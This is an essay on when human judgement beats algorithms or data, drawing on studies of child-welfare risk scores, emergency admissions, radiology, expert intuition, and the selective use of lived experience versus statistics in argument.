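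In an American county, teams of about five social workers review reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family, and they send one for about 30 per cent of reports. In a trial with 4,681 cases, the teams could consult an algorithm's score for a randomly chosen set of families. The score, from 1 to 20, used past child-welfare records to predict how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

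Children whose cases came with a score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group. The teams investigated no more families than before, but they investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. They didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led them to spend more time on things it didn't cover, such as who was living in the home and what had changed recently.

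The workers may also have been judging whether a visit would help, which mattered more to their decision than the algorithm's prediction of how much danger a child was in. A family with a long record may already be getting all the help the county can offer, while a visit might do a great deal for a family whose circumstances have suddenly changed.

Because the trial chose at random which teams got the scores, it is good evidence that workers with a score protect children better than workers without one. It is less certain that they did better than the algorithm would have done alone, since the law and practical difficulties ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison indirectly and concluded that the workers with a score probably did better.

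Other studies of child protection and bail have mixed results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which staff at a child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the family's risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. The paper also describes a Kentucky reform that gave judges a default bail decision based on risk scores. Judges more often replaced the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

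Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with an AI system, people alone and the system alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better.

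This makes sense if people who know a subject well can also tell when a system is wrong about it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the size of the average loss may not apply to later systems. The pattern still suggests finding out whether the person or the system is more accurate alone before deciding whether to keep the power to override.

### Does the person know something the data lack?

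Someone can be less accurate than a formula and still have useful information that it lacks, so comparing their accuracy doesn't show whether the person's judgment could improve the prediction. A doctor may see that a patient is much frailer than the blood tests suggest, but interpret the tests so carelessly that the formula is still more accurate overall. In 2023, Alur and colleagues devised a test for whether a person has this kind of extra information.

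1. For each past case, collect the formula's inputs, the person's judgement and the outcome.
2. Pair up cases that have identical inputs, so that no formula using those inputs could tell the two apart.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the person's two judgements, so that each case gets the judgement meant for the other.
4. Count the mistakes in the set of judgements that results, and repeat the coin tosses many times.
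5. Compare these totals with the number of mistakes that the person actually made.

If the person knows nothing beyond the inputs, it doesn't matter which member of a pair got which judgement, and the swapped sets will have about as many mistakes as the real one. If the real judgements have fewer mistakes than nearly all the swapped sets, the person must have been using something beyond the inputs.

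Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who arrived at emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and the test used the nine inputs from the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment for the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

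| Rule | Patients admitted | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Official guidelines consider patients who score 0 or 1 safe to send home. A hospital that followed them would have made more correct decisions than the doctors did and missed very few patients in danger. The last rule produces the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want it, because it sends home more than a quarter of the patients who turn out to need care.

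The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would not have changed the number of mistakes, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. Among the other 44, swapping would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, a split this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in ten billion times.

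So the doctors almost certainly did know something more, but it improved few decisions. They got both patients right in 42 of the 44 pairs, while random swapping would have got both right in 22 on average. Those 20 extra pairs amount to 40 more correct decisions out of 2,000, or 2 per cent. The figure might have been larger if the doctors had not admitted nearly everyone.

The test assumes that the judgement doesn't affect the outcome, which may not be quite true here. A patient in a hospital bed may be more likely to have an urgent procedure than an identical patient at home. Alur and colleagues think this matters little, because a different specialist decides on the procedure and their study counted patients who had to come back.

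A positive result also doesn't show which cases the person should decide. In a 2024 study of the same hospitals, Alur and colleagues sorted patients into 669 groups so that everyone in a group had identical inputs, but most groups had only a handful of people, too few to show where the doctors' judgement helped.

### Cases that look alike to every algorithm

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*) got round this problem by using larger groups of cases that a whole set of algorithms can't usefully tell apart. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Over all 500, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But on the 148 X-rays (29.6 per cent) where every algorithm predicted a collapsed lung, each radiologist's answers correlated with the truth better than the algorithms'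 did.

That is a lower bar than it sounds, because an algorithm that gives the same answer every time has a correlation of zero. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and the other 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so she got 107 patients right, compared with 106 for the algorithms. A second radiologist also got 107 right, and the third got 97. The radiologists saw something that the algorithms missed, but whether a hospital should let them override the algorithms depends on how bad it is to miss a collapsed lung compared with treating a healthy one.

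The study also took the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer. If radiologists share habits unrelated to the patient's lung, they will agree with each other more than an algorithm agrees with them, and that agreement will look like knowledge.

### Advisers who act instead of predicting

The test is harder to interpret when people act on a case instead of predicting its outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to a programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers decided how to help. In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, those in the programme had higher marks after four years and were more likely to have graduated after six.

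The five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and logged what they did in each using a list of 20 actions, such as sending a student to a careers counsellor. Five of these actions had a statistically significant link to how students later did, even among students who looked alike in the data. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. These five made up about two thirds of the actions the advisers recorded, and the advisers' notes often mention money troubles or personal circumstances that a university database wouldn't contain.

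The advisers may have been choosing the right students for each action. But if careers advice helps everybody, students who got it will do better even if the adviser picked them by tossing a coin. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of what advisers did can't by themselves show that they chose well, and they describe passing the test as necessary for expertise but not sufficient. To find out whether advisers choose well, a university would have to let them choose for some students and assign the same actions at random to others.

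The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advice, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgement. The programme ran at eleven institutions and had a significant benefit only at Georgia State.

Some decisions have no outcome to check. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues at a selective American university, admissions officers read 19,545 applications, each with a score from one of two equally accurate algorithms. The two algorithms often disagreed about the same applicant, but which score an officer saw made almost no difference to who got in, so the officers were clearly using their own judgement. Nobody can count their mistakes, though, because the university has no agreed measure of which applicants it should have admitted.

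## Where reliable intuitions come from

The few bail judges whose overrides helped had about as much experience as the judges whose overrides did harm, so years in a job are a poor guide to whose judgement deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein, who had expected to disagree with each other, agreed that an intuition is likely to be sound if the situation contains cues that reliably go with the outcome and the person has had a good chance to learn them.

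### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players, wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, something in a situation acts as a cue, the cue brings up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A small child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how, and on Simon's view a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing the same kind of thing.

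The best evidence comes from chess. Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe how the two researchers briefly showed people a chess position and asked them to recall it. Masters did much better than novices if the position came from a real game, but no better if the pieces were placed at random. Their advantage therefore came from knowledge of chess rather than better memory.

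Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco found something similar among commanders of firefighting crews. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), they asked commanders about difficult incidents, expecting to hear that the commanders had weighed two options against each other. Fewer than 12 per cent of the 156 decisions they examined showed any sign of such a comparison. In over 80 per cent, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and chose the action that usually suited it. Commanders then imagined carrying out the action. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or moved on to the next one that came to mind.

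These interviews show how commanders decide, but not how often their decisions are right. Kahneman and Klein accept that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, and that researchers in Klein's field mostly identify experts by what colleagues think of them.

Memory also supplies answers when a person has no skill. Kahneman and Klein ask readers to guess the final grades of Julie, a university student who could read fluently at four. Most people immediately think of grades as impressive as her early reading. Suppose she read better than 98 per cent of four-year-olds, which is about two standard deviations above average, and the correlation between early reading and university grades is 0.2. The best forecast is then only 0.4 standard deviations above average, better than about 66 per cent of students. People have answered the easier question of how advanced Julie was as a child,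 and that answer comes to mind as readily as a good move does to a chess master.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein call an environment "high-validity" if cues that people could in principle identify have stable links to what happens next. Such an environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the cards and the betting contain information the player can use to improve the odds. Kahneman and Klein think investors, by contrast, can learn almost nothing that helps them predict share prices, because if public information could predict a rise, others would already have bought the shares and pushed the price up.

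A person also needs enough practice, with quick, clear feedback. The amount depends on the task. Chess masters may need 10,000 hours, though Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. A child learns to recognise dogs with far less practice. Larrick and Feiler add that people stop improving if their practice never challenges them, so a tennis player who spends 10,000 hours beating beginners won't become a master.

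People feel confident when their information is consistent, whether or not it is any good, so confidence isn't one of the conditions for reliable intuition. Suppose an interviewer has two impressions of a candidate, each of which correlates with later performance at 0.3. If the impressions are unrelated, combining them raises the correlation to 0.42. If they correlate with each other at 0.9, combining them raises it only to 0.31. The highly correlated impressions will nearly always agree, so the interviewer will feel surer of them, even though together they predict performance less well.

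Confidence can be a good guide once the conditions for reliable intuition hold. Larrick and Feiler report that when meteorologists gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained 90 per cent of the time. In most studies, people who are 90 per cent sure of a prediction are right only about 70 per cent of the time. For years, the forecasters had learned within a day whether each forecast was right.

### Four cases

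In 1993, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter published a study of 22 experienced nurses in a unit for newborn babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and worked out which signs they were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training course.

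Both conditions probably hold here. An infection is likely to change how a baby looks and behaves before a test detects it, and the nurse soon learns the result. She also finds out about the cases she missed, because those babies become visibly ill.

Even so, interviews about memorable incidents don't show how often nurses felt the same alarm about a healthy baby. A later study, Miletello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), has a similar limitation. It covered 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts in assessing patients, along with five less experienced nurses. Nominations are a sensible way to find people to interview, but a count of correct and false alarms would be better evidence of skill.

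Kahneman's assessments of army officer candidates, which proved almost worthless, fared badly on both conditions. Mistake Bank (2011) reproduces his account, in which assessors judged candidates by a group exercise, apparently a weak cue to their performance months later. The officer school gave honest feedback, but only every few months and only on candidates who reached the school.

Kahneman later recommended using such impressions only after breaking up the problem and judging each part independently, advice Duke quotes in *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*. If an interviewer rates punctuality before asking about leadership, a charming first answer is less likely to influence both ratings and make them agree for no good reason.

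The third case is an early twentieth-century doctor in a New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. The doctor believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill. He didn't wash his hands between patients, and the ones he expected to fall ill invariably did, because he was infecting them.

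Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if its feedback is missing, poor or misleading. One doctor predicted which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because his hands spread the disease. He had plenty of practice and unmistakable results, so anyone who checked only his record would have trusted him. His mistake would have come to light if he had looked at the tongues without touching them.

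Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts for many years and found that they predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because small accidents can have huge effects, and they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. Feedback is also poor, because someone who predicts what a country will look like in 20 years can learn from only one or two such forecasts in a career, and can often argue about whether they came true.

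### How feedback goes missing

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where people learn from the setting where they apply what they learned. They call an environment kind if the two match, apart from random differences. Hiring is not kind in this sense, because a manager learns only from the people she hired but has to judge everyone who applies.

Missing information sometimes skews an estimate in a predictable direction. Suppose a baker makes 100 loaves a day, and customers want 80, 100 or 120 loaves equally often. He sells 80, 100 and 100, an average of about 93, although average demand is 100. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which people kept underestimating demand for this reason, even when they were trained in managing stock and paid for accuracy.

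People can also cause the gap by avoiding whatever once went badly, which researchers call the "hot stove" effect. If a restaurant serves a good meal four times out of five, one new customer in five will have a bad first meal. Those who never go back will keep their mistaken opinion, while those who had a good meal will return and form a more accurate one. This sort of error persists because people who avoid something stop getting the experience that could correct it.

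### Skilled at one task, not at the next

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts and sorted their professions by how well they performed. The good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. The poor ones included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

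In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argues that competence depends partly on the task. Professions whose experts tend to perform well mostly judge things, while those whose experts tend to perform poorly mostly predict what people will do, which has many hidden causes. He also thought it helped if what experts judge stays the same, but this can't be essential, since meteorologists predict the weather well even though it keeps changing.

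Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning that someone has real skill at some of their tasks and little at others, and they think it is the rule rather than the exception. They and Larrick and Feiler give these examples:

| Who | Better at | Worse at |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Checking what customers owe a firm | Spotting signs of fraud |
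| Weather forecasters | Predicting temperature and rain | Predicting hail |
| Financial analysts | Valuing a company | Predicting changes in its share price |
| Sports experts | Estimating the margin of victory | Picking teams that will beat the bookmakers' margin |
| American football scouts | Telling better college players from worse ones | Choosing better than rival teams |

The last three rows have the same explanation. An analyst can value a company because earnings and growth are good cues, but other analysts use them too, so the price already reflects them. A football scout may be far better than a fan at judging players and still have no advantage over other scouts.

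People who move from a task they know to a similar one often don't notice that their skill no longer applies. An analyst who has correctly valued many companies may feel just as sure when predicting tomorrow's share price. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) also argues for assessing judges task by task. A judge could be good at spotting a weak legal argument and bad at guessing which defendants will miss their court dates.

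An expert's intuition can also fail within a single task when the situation is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel had unexpectedly lost its heat protection. The crews had plenty of experience with fires, but not with that kind of damage. Klein stresses that good experts can often tell when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. Kahneman is more worried about people who use their knowledge to answer questions it doesn't cover.

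### Everyday judgements

Most people are good at reading a close friend's mood. Kahneman and Klein remark that anyone can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice on the phone. The cues are real, the listener has had hundreds of conversations to learn from, and the friend often confirms the guess. But when a friend says "I'm fine" and isn't, the listener wrongly learns that the guess was mistaken. It is also easier to tell that a friend is upset than to tell why.

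People's intuitions about their own street are more reliable for some judgments than for others. Farnam Street quotes Simon as saying that a streetwise resident of a slum has good intuitions about situations that often come up there. A resident who changes trains every day can probably tell when the platform feels different from a normal evening. She is less likely to know which men are thieves, because if she moves away from someone who worries her, she doesn't find out whether he would have robbed her. She may come to feel that moving away has saved her many times, even if nobody was going to rob her.

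Her sense that crime is rising nationally deserves much less trust, because she gets no feedback on the platform if she is wrong about the country.

Experience can mislead people about what cured an illness, just as it misled the typhoid doctor about his forecasts. Someone who takes a herbal remedy for every cold gets quick, clear feedback that seems to confirm it works, but the colds would have ended anyway. An asthma patient whose breathing has eased within minutes on each of the many times she used her inhaler has far better evidence, because attacks don't usually end so quickly. Expectation may still account for some of her relief.

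### When less information helps

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer says in *We Know More Than We Can Tell* (2023) that many researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see errors in people's judgement even when there are none. He complains that they often test students on unfamiliar problems, with no opportunity to learn, and then draw conclusions about intuition in general.

Gigerenzer's own examples come from people who have practised. Researchers showed experienced handball players a short video of a game, froze it, and asked what they would do. The players answered at once, then studied the frozen picture and answered again. Many changed their minds, but their first choice was usually better. Experienced golfers also putted better with only a few seconds to play than with unlimited time, while novices did better with more time. Gigerenzer calls taking the first option that comes to mind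 the "fluency heuristic". A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores some of the information.

Extra information can also make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Reading a list of the visible signs before seeing the photograph made trainees more accurate, but it made dermatologists and family doctors less accurate, apparently because it drew their attention to signs that didn't matter.

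A simple rule can predict better than a complicated one even when the person using it has no special skill. Suppose an ice-cream seller's daily sales vary by about 10 for reasons she can't track, and a typical change in humidity shifts them by 1. If she ignores humidity, her forecasts will typically be off by 1 as a result. If she estimates its effect from *n* days of records, her estimate will be off by about 10/√*n*, because the other variation blurs it. She therefore needs more than 100 days of records before including humidity is likely to improve her forecasts.

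Gigerenzer's sporting examples support the two conditions more than they challenge them. A handball player sees the result within seconds and has thousands of chances to learn. The experiments also compare players' first thoughts with their second thoughts, so they don't show that intuition would beat a good statistical model. Gigerenzer defines an intuition as a feeling based on long experience, which excludes many of the hunches that Kahneman studied. The definition still includes the typhoid doctor's hunches, which long experience only made more dangerous.

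### Where the conditions fall short

Experiments that improve the feedback people get offer some support for the account. Hogarth and colleagues report that when people could watch simulated outcomes one after another, they gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The simulation provided the accurate, plentiful feedback that daily life often lacks. But someone has to program it with the right probabilities, so it won't persuade a person who thinks those probabilities are wrong.

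Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good judgement. Kahneman and Klein note that baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn, yet paid too much attention to a player's looks and missed things that mattered. Larrick and Feiler add that teams overvalued speed relative to patience and power in hitting until statistical analysis became popular. The useful cues had been available throughout that time. Helm, McCormick and Reyna also cite research in which experts were more biased than novices in their own field in some circumstances.

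People can also learn from others' mistakes. Larrick and Feiler observe that nobody now needs to try poisonous mushrooms, because earlier people did and passed on the lesson. Medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they treat anyone. A novice with good teachers can therefore have better judgement than a self-taught veteran. But teachers can also pass on mistakes, as doctors did when they taught bloodletting for centuries.

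The hardest problem is knowing whether an environment is valid. Kahneman and Klein concede that this is "not always easy", and say that the result of Tetlock's study was not obvious when he began it. One test is whether the cues have a plausible reason to work, such as the strain that a fire puts on a building before it collapses. That helps, but a plausible theory can be wrong, as François Broussais's theory of fevers was. Another test is whether any person or formula predicts the outcome better than chance. Success shows that there is something to learn, but failure may only mean that nobody has found it yet, as in baseball.

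The conditions are useful as a test only if someone decides whether they hold before looking at the expert's results. Otherwise, one can always explain an expert's failure by saying that the feedback must have been poor.

People can sometimes check an intuition's validity without the statistics they are arguing about. A hospital can compare a nurse's warnings with blood tests without knowing how common infections are nationally. But the resident can only get feedback on her sense of national crime trends from counts of crime, in police records or victim surveys. If she rejects all of them, she has had no feedback, so she has no reason to think her sense of the trend is a skilled judgement. The counts might still be wrong, but she would need a better count to show that, just as the people of Flint needed their own water tests.

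## The problem of trusting experience selectively

Hardly anyone rejects all statistics in favour of their own experience, as the resident at the station could do with crime counts. A man might cite the crime rate when a neighbour complains about immigrants, then cite something that happened to his brother to dispute a study of police stops. He may have a good reason for treating the two cases differently, but if he doesn't, he is picking whichever kind of evidence supports what he already thinks.

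### The symmetry argument

Ilya Somin's post in Reason contains an argument against letting lived experience outrank data. It has three premises:

1. If one group's experience outranks data because its members lived through it, every other group's experience outranks data for the same reason.
2. Groups, and members of the same group, draw incompatible conclusions from what they have lived through.
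3. Nobody can accept incompatible conclusions.

If these are true, nobody can consistently follow the rule that lived experience outranks data.

Somin takes his examples from both sides of American politics. Progressives often cite the experience of women and racial minorities. But relatives of people killed by undocumented immigrants spoke at the 2016 Republican convention, and Somin says their loss doesn't change the fact that immigrants, including undocumented ones, have much lower crime rates than native-born Americans. He also mentions white men who believe affirmative action has victimised them, and ethnic nationalists who believe immigration has damaged their culture and prospects. Anyone who accepts a woman's experience of sexism as proof of how common sexism is would have to accept these people's experiences as proof of their claims too.

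People also disagree about the same place. In the Astral Codex Ten comments on crime, one Chicago resident writes that signs of "societal rot" are everywhere and that gunshots around the corner are now normal. Another, who has owned a home in central Chicago for 15 years, says their whole family and their neighbours feel safer than a few years ago, and far safer than in the 1980s and 90s. Both may be right about their own streets, and they contradict each other only if they are talking about Chicago as a whole.

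So the argument counts against only the conclusions people draw from their experiences. According to Quillette, the Facebook group of the news site Vox banned comments that "invalidate the lived experiences of group members". The moderators could apply this rule to everyone if it protected only members' accounts of what had happened to them. But if it also protected their conclusions, and one member said that immigration had made her town dangerous while an immigrant replied that the town was safe, each would break the rule by disagreeing with the other.

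Standpoint theorists would deny the first premise, because they claim an advantage only for disadvantaged groups, and only on matters their disadvantage bears on. That difference is relevant, but people can't always tell from experience whether they meet those conditions. Suppose a college rejects 9,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have been admitted without affirmative action. All 9,000 know what rejection is like, but none can tell from the letter whether they are among the 100. A black applicant who suspects an employer of turning him down because of his race has the same difficulty, as did the driver with the speeding ticket.

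Limiting the rule to one group doesn't work either. Barack Obama and Clarence Thomas drew such different lessons from similar lives that, as Somin says, crediting one means rejecting much of the other. Somin thinks Thomas may have experienced more racism, because he grew up in segregated Georgia. If more experience meant more authority, Thomas's conservative conclusions would carry more weight, which is probably not what most people who appeal to black Americans' experience have in mind.

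### Whether the majority decides

Letting a group's majority view win would favour Obama, but it would also mean relying on data, because finding out what most members think takes a survey. Anyone who does this is ranking one statistic, about opinions, above others, rather than ranking experience above data. This problem is more basic than Somin's objection that majorities can be ignorant or partisan. Majority opinion also doesn't help when the majorities of two groups disagree.

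A majority can still be good evidence. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, that falls to about 16 per cent. Taking a majority magnifies whatever tendency the individuals have. People who have dealt with a complaints office are probably better than chance at saying whether it answers letters, because each has seen whether it answered their own. They have no such advantage in predicting what a new law would do. If all 101 took their opinion from the same news channel, their answers together would be little better evidence than one person's.

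Majority opinion does settle questions about what most members of a group want or find insulting, because those are questions about their opinions.

### Good reasons for treating cases differently

Somin trusts experience selectively himself. He counts the testimony of Holocaust survivors as an important part of the evidence that the Holocaust happened, but says that survivors rarely have special insight into how to prevent another. This is consistent because survivors saw what happened to them but not what would have stopped it. The same distinction applies to any witness, whatever their politics.

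It is generally fair to trust one person's experience and doubt another's if the two cases differ in something that affects how likely each person is to be right, and if one can check for that difference without knowing what either person concluded. "She was in the room" meets both conditions, and so does "he finds out within a day whether his forecasts are right". "She's on the right side" does not. "His story rings true" usually doesn't either, because whether a story rings true depends partly on what the listener already believes.

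The difference also has to be stated beforehand. People often say that they trust their intuition except where it has proved wrong, but nobody can apply that rule until the outcome is known. Suppose a man guesses 20 coin tosses and gets ten right. Looking back, he can trust those ten, reject the others and feel that his policy has never failed, but it doesn't help him predict the next toss.

He could decide instead to distrust the kind of intuition that has proved wrong. He can apply this rule in advance, but he has to say which kind he means. If a manager has a bad feeling about an applicant who turns out to be excellent, the mistake could be classed as a hunch about people, a hunch about strangers or a hunch he had just before lunch. If he always chooses the narrowest description, he can go on trusting nearly all his hunches however many fail.

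He may also find a pattern that isn't there. Suppose he has had 20 hunches, no better than coin tosses, and divides them in half in ten different ways, such as mornings against afternoons. Even if none of the divisions has anything to do with being right, there is about a 36 per cent chance that at least one half will contain eight or more correct hunches out of ten. He might conclude that his judgement is good in the mornings, but to check he would have to write that down and test it on his next 20 hunches.

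### How people treat evidence they dislike

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence on their own side at face value and examine evidence against it critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read and rated two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one method couldn't explain the results.

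| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well done: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both preferred the study that agreed with them, mainly after reading the details. When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups said it had moved them towards its conclusion. Then they read how the researchers had done the study, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. After that, opponents said the study finding deterrence had made them more opposed to the death penalty, by 0.9 points, and supporters said the other study had made them more in favour, by 0.7. Every study has weaknesses, and knowing about them let the students discount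 the study they disliked.

An appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* describes a repeat of the experiment with 118 people online in 2014, which produced very similar ratings. But the paper disputes the conclusion that mixed evidence pushes people further apart, because the students in 1979 estimated their own change of opinion and there was no comparison group that read something else. When other people were given randomly chosen mixtures of studies, they moved towards the evidence they read. Among those with moderate views, each study finding deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study finding none lowered it by about as much. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* also found that people only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence.

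It can be rational to rate a study lower because of its conclusion. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always get the right answer, and the other half are worthless and equally likely to give either answer. A woman has good evidence that makes her 90 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder. If a study agrees with her, the chance that it is sound rises to 64 per cent (0.45/0.70). If it disagrees, the chance falls to 17 per cent (0.05/0.30). She is right to trust the study that contradicts her less, but it should still lower her confidence from 90 per cent to 75. If she reads one study of each kind, she should end up at 90 per cent again, no surer than when she started. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that opinions can move apart even when everyone evaluates the evidence without bias, so polarization alone doesn't prove that anyone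 is biased.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people react to unwelcome news about themselves. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes Daniel Gilbert, who ran the speed-dating experiment, describing the study. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed a change meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People who took the unchanged strip as bad news waited longer before accepting the result than people who took it as good news.

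The same 1992 paper reports an experiment in which people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it damning. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. According to Gilbert in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something good, while people who disliked him turned over a few and stopped.

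Stopping the search at different points, as people did in these experiments, can mislead someone even if they misread nothing. Suppose a medical test gives a false all-clear to 20 per cent of people who are ill. An ill man takes it up to three times, stopping at the first all-clear. If the errors are independent, his chance of wrongly believing that he is healthy is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). Checking a surprising result is sensible, but he needed to decide how many tests to take, and how to combine them, before he saw any results.

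### "Isolated demands for rigor"

In Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), Scott Alexander gave the name "isolated demand for rigor" to a strict standard that someone applies only where it helps them. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the American West. Whenever a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same from one moment to the next, so the cow he took is not the cow the rancher owned. But when he puts his takings in the bank, he expects the banker to recognise him the next day.

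Alexander's scientific example is a "Science Czar" who judges research on the minimum wage. When economists find that it helps, with a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in 20, he asks for one in 100. When they meet that standard, he asks for a randomised trial. When they provide one, he worries about unpublished studies that found nothing. Then someone reports that the minimum wage seemed to make things slightly worse in six restaurants in Ohio, a result too weak to rule out chance, and he declares the question closed. Each of his objections is reasonable by itself, so his bias shows only when they are compared with his acceptance of the restaurant result.

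Alexander says he often sees the same thing in medicine. Someone gets excited about a study finding that a mineral cures cancer, and dismisses 20 earlier studies that found no effect on the grounds that medical research is unreliable. But at the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 20 studies of a useless remedy will find an effect by chance, so one success and 20 failures are roughly what we would expect if the mineral did nothing.

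People also trust experience selectively. Someone may ask whether a story is typical when a political opponent tells it, then pass on an ally's story without asking. Somin advises asking the same questions about each story: whether it is true, whether it is representative, and whether logic and evidence support the policy conclusion the speaker draws from it.

Catching someone making an isolated demand for rigor shows that they are biased, but not that they are wrong. If the first minimum-wage study really was weak, the Science Czar's bias doesn't make it stronger. Different standards can also be fair when some mistakes do more harm than others. A doctor should want much better evidence for a dangerous operation than for a hot drink, regardless of what she hopes each will do.

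### Persuasive stories and strong evidence

People might be able to rely on stories selectively if the most convincing stories were also the best evidence. Several experiments suggest otherwise.

Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, asked 251 Americans what would make them respect the opinion of someone who disagreed with them on a moral issue. Of these, 56 per cent said facts and statistics, and 21 per cent said personal experience. But when other participants read about particular opponents, they had more respect for those who cited experience than for those who cited facts. In one study of 1,565 people, the average respect rating was 4.71 for opponents who cited a personal experience with guns and 4.28 for those who cited a real statistic, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

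Experiences of harm earned the most respect. In another of the studies, political opponents who had used a gun to protect their family from an intruder, or had suffered something comparable, scored 5.34 for respect. Those with a harmless experience, such as taking a firearm safety course, scored 4.55, and those who cited facts scored 3.95. Supporters and opponents of gun control both gave more respect to someone on the other side who told a story of harm, although the stories supported opposite policies. The respect a story earns therefore can't show which policy is better.

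In the last study, 1,412 people read about someone who disagreed with them on immigration policy. He was an ordinary person with a relevant experience, an ordinary person who cited facts, or a scientist who cited his own research. Participants rated the experience as truest (4.77), then the research (4.47), then the facts (3.75). This ranking can be reasonable, because the claim that one man lost his job is much narrower than a claim about how immigration affects employment, and so easier to believe. But it would be a mistake to treat the story as better support for a policy because it is more likely to be true.

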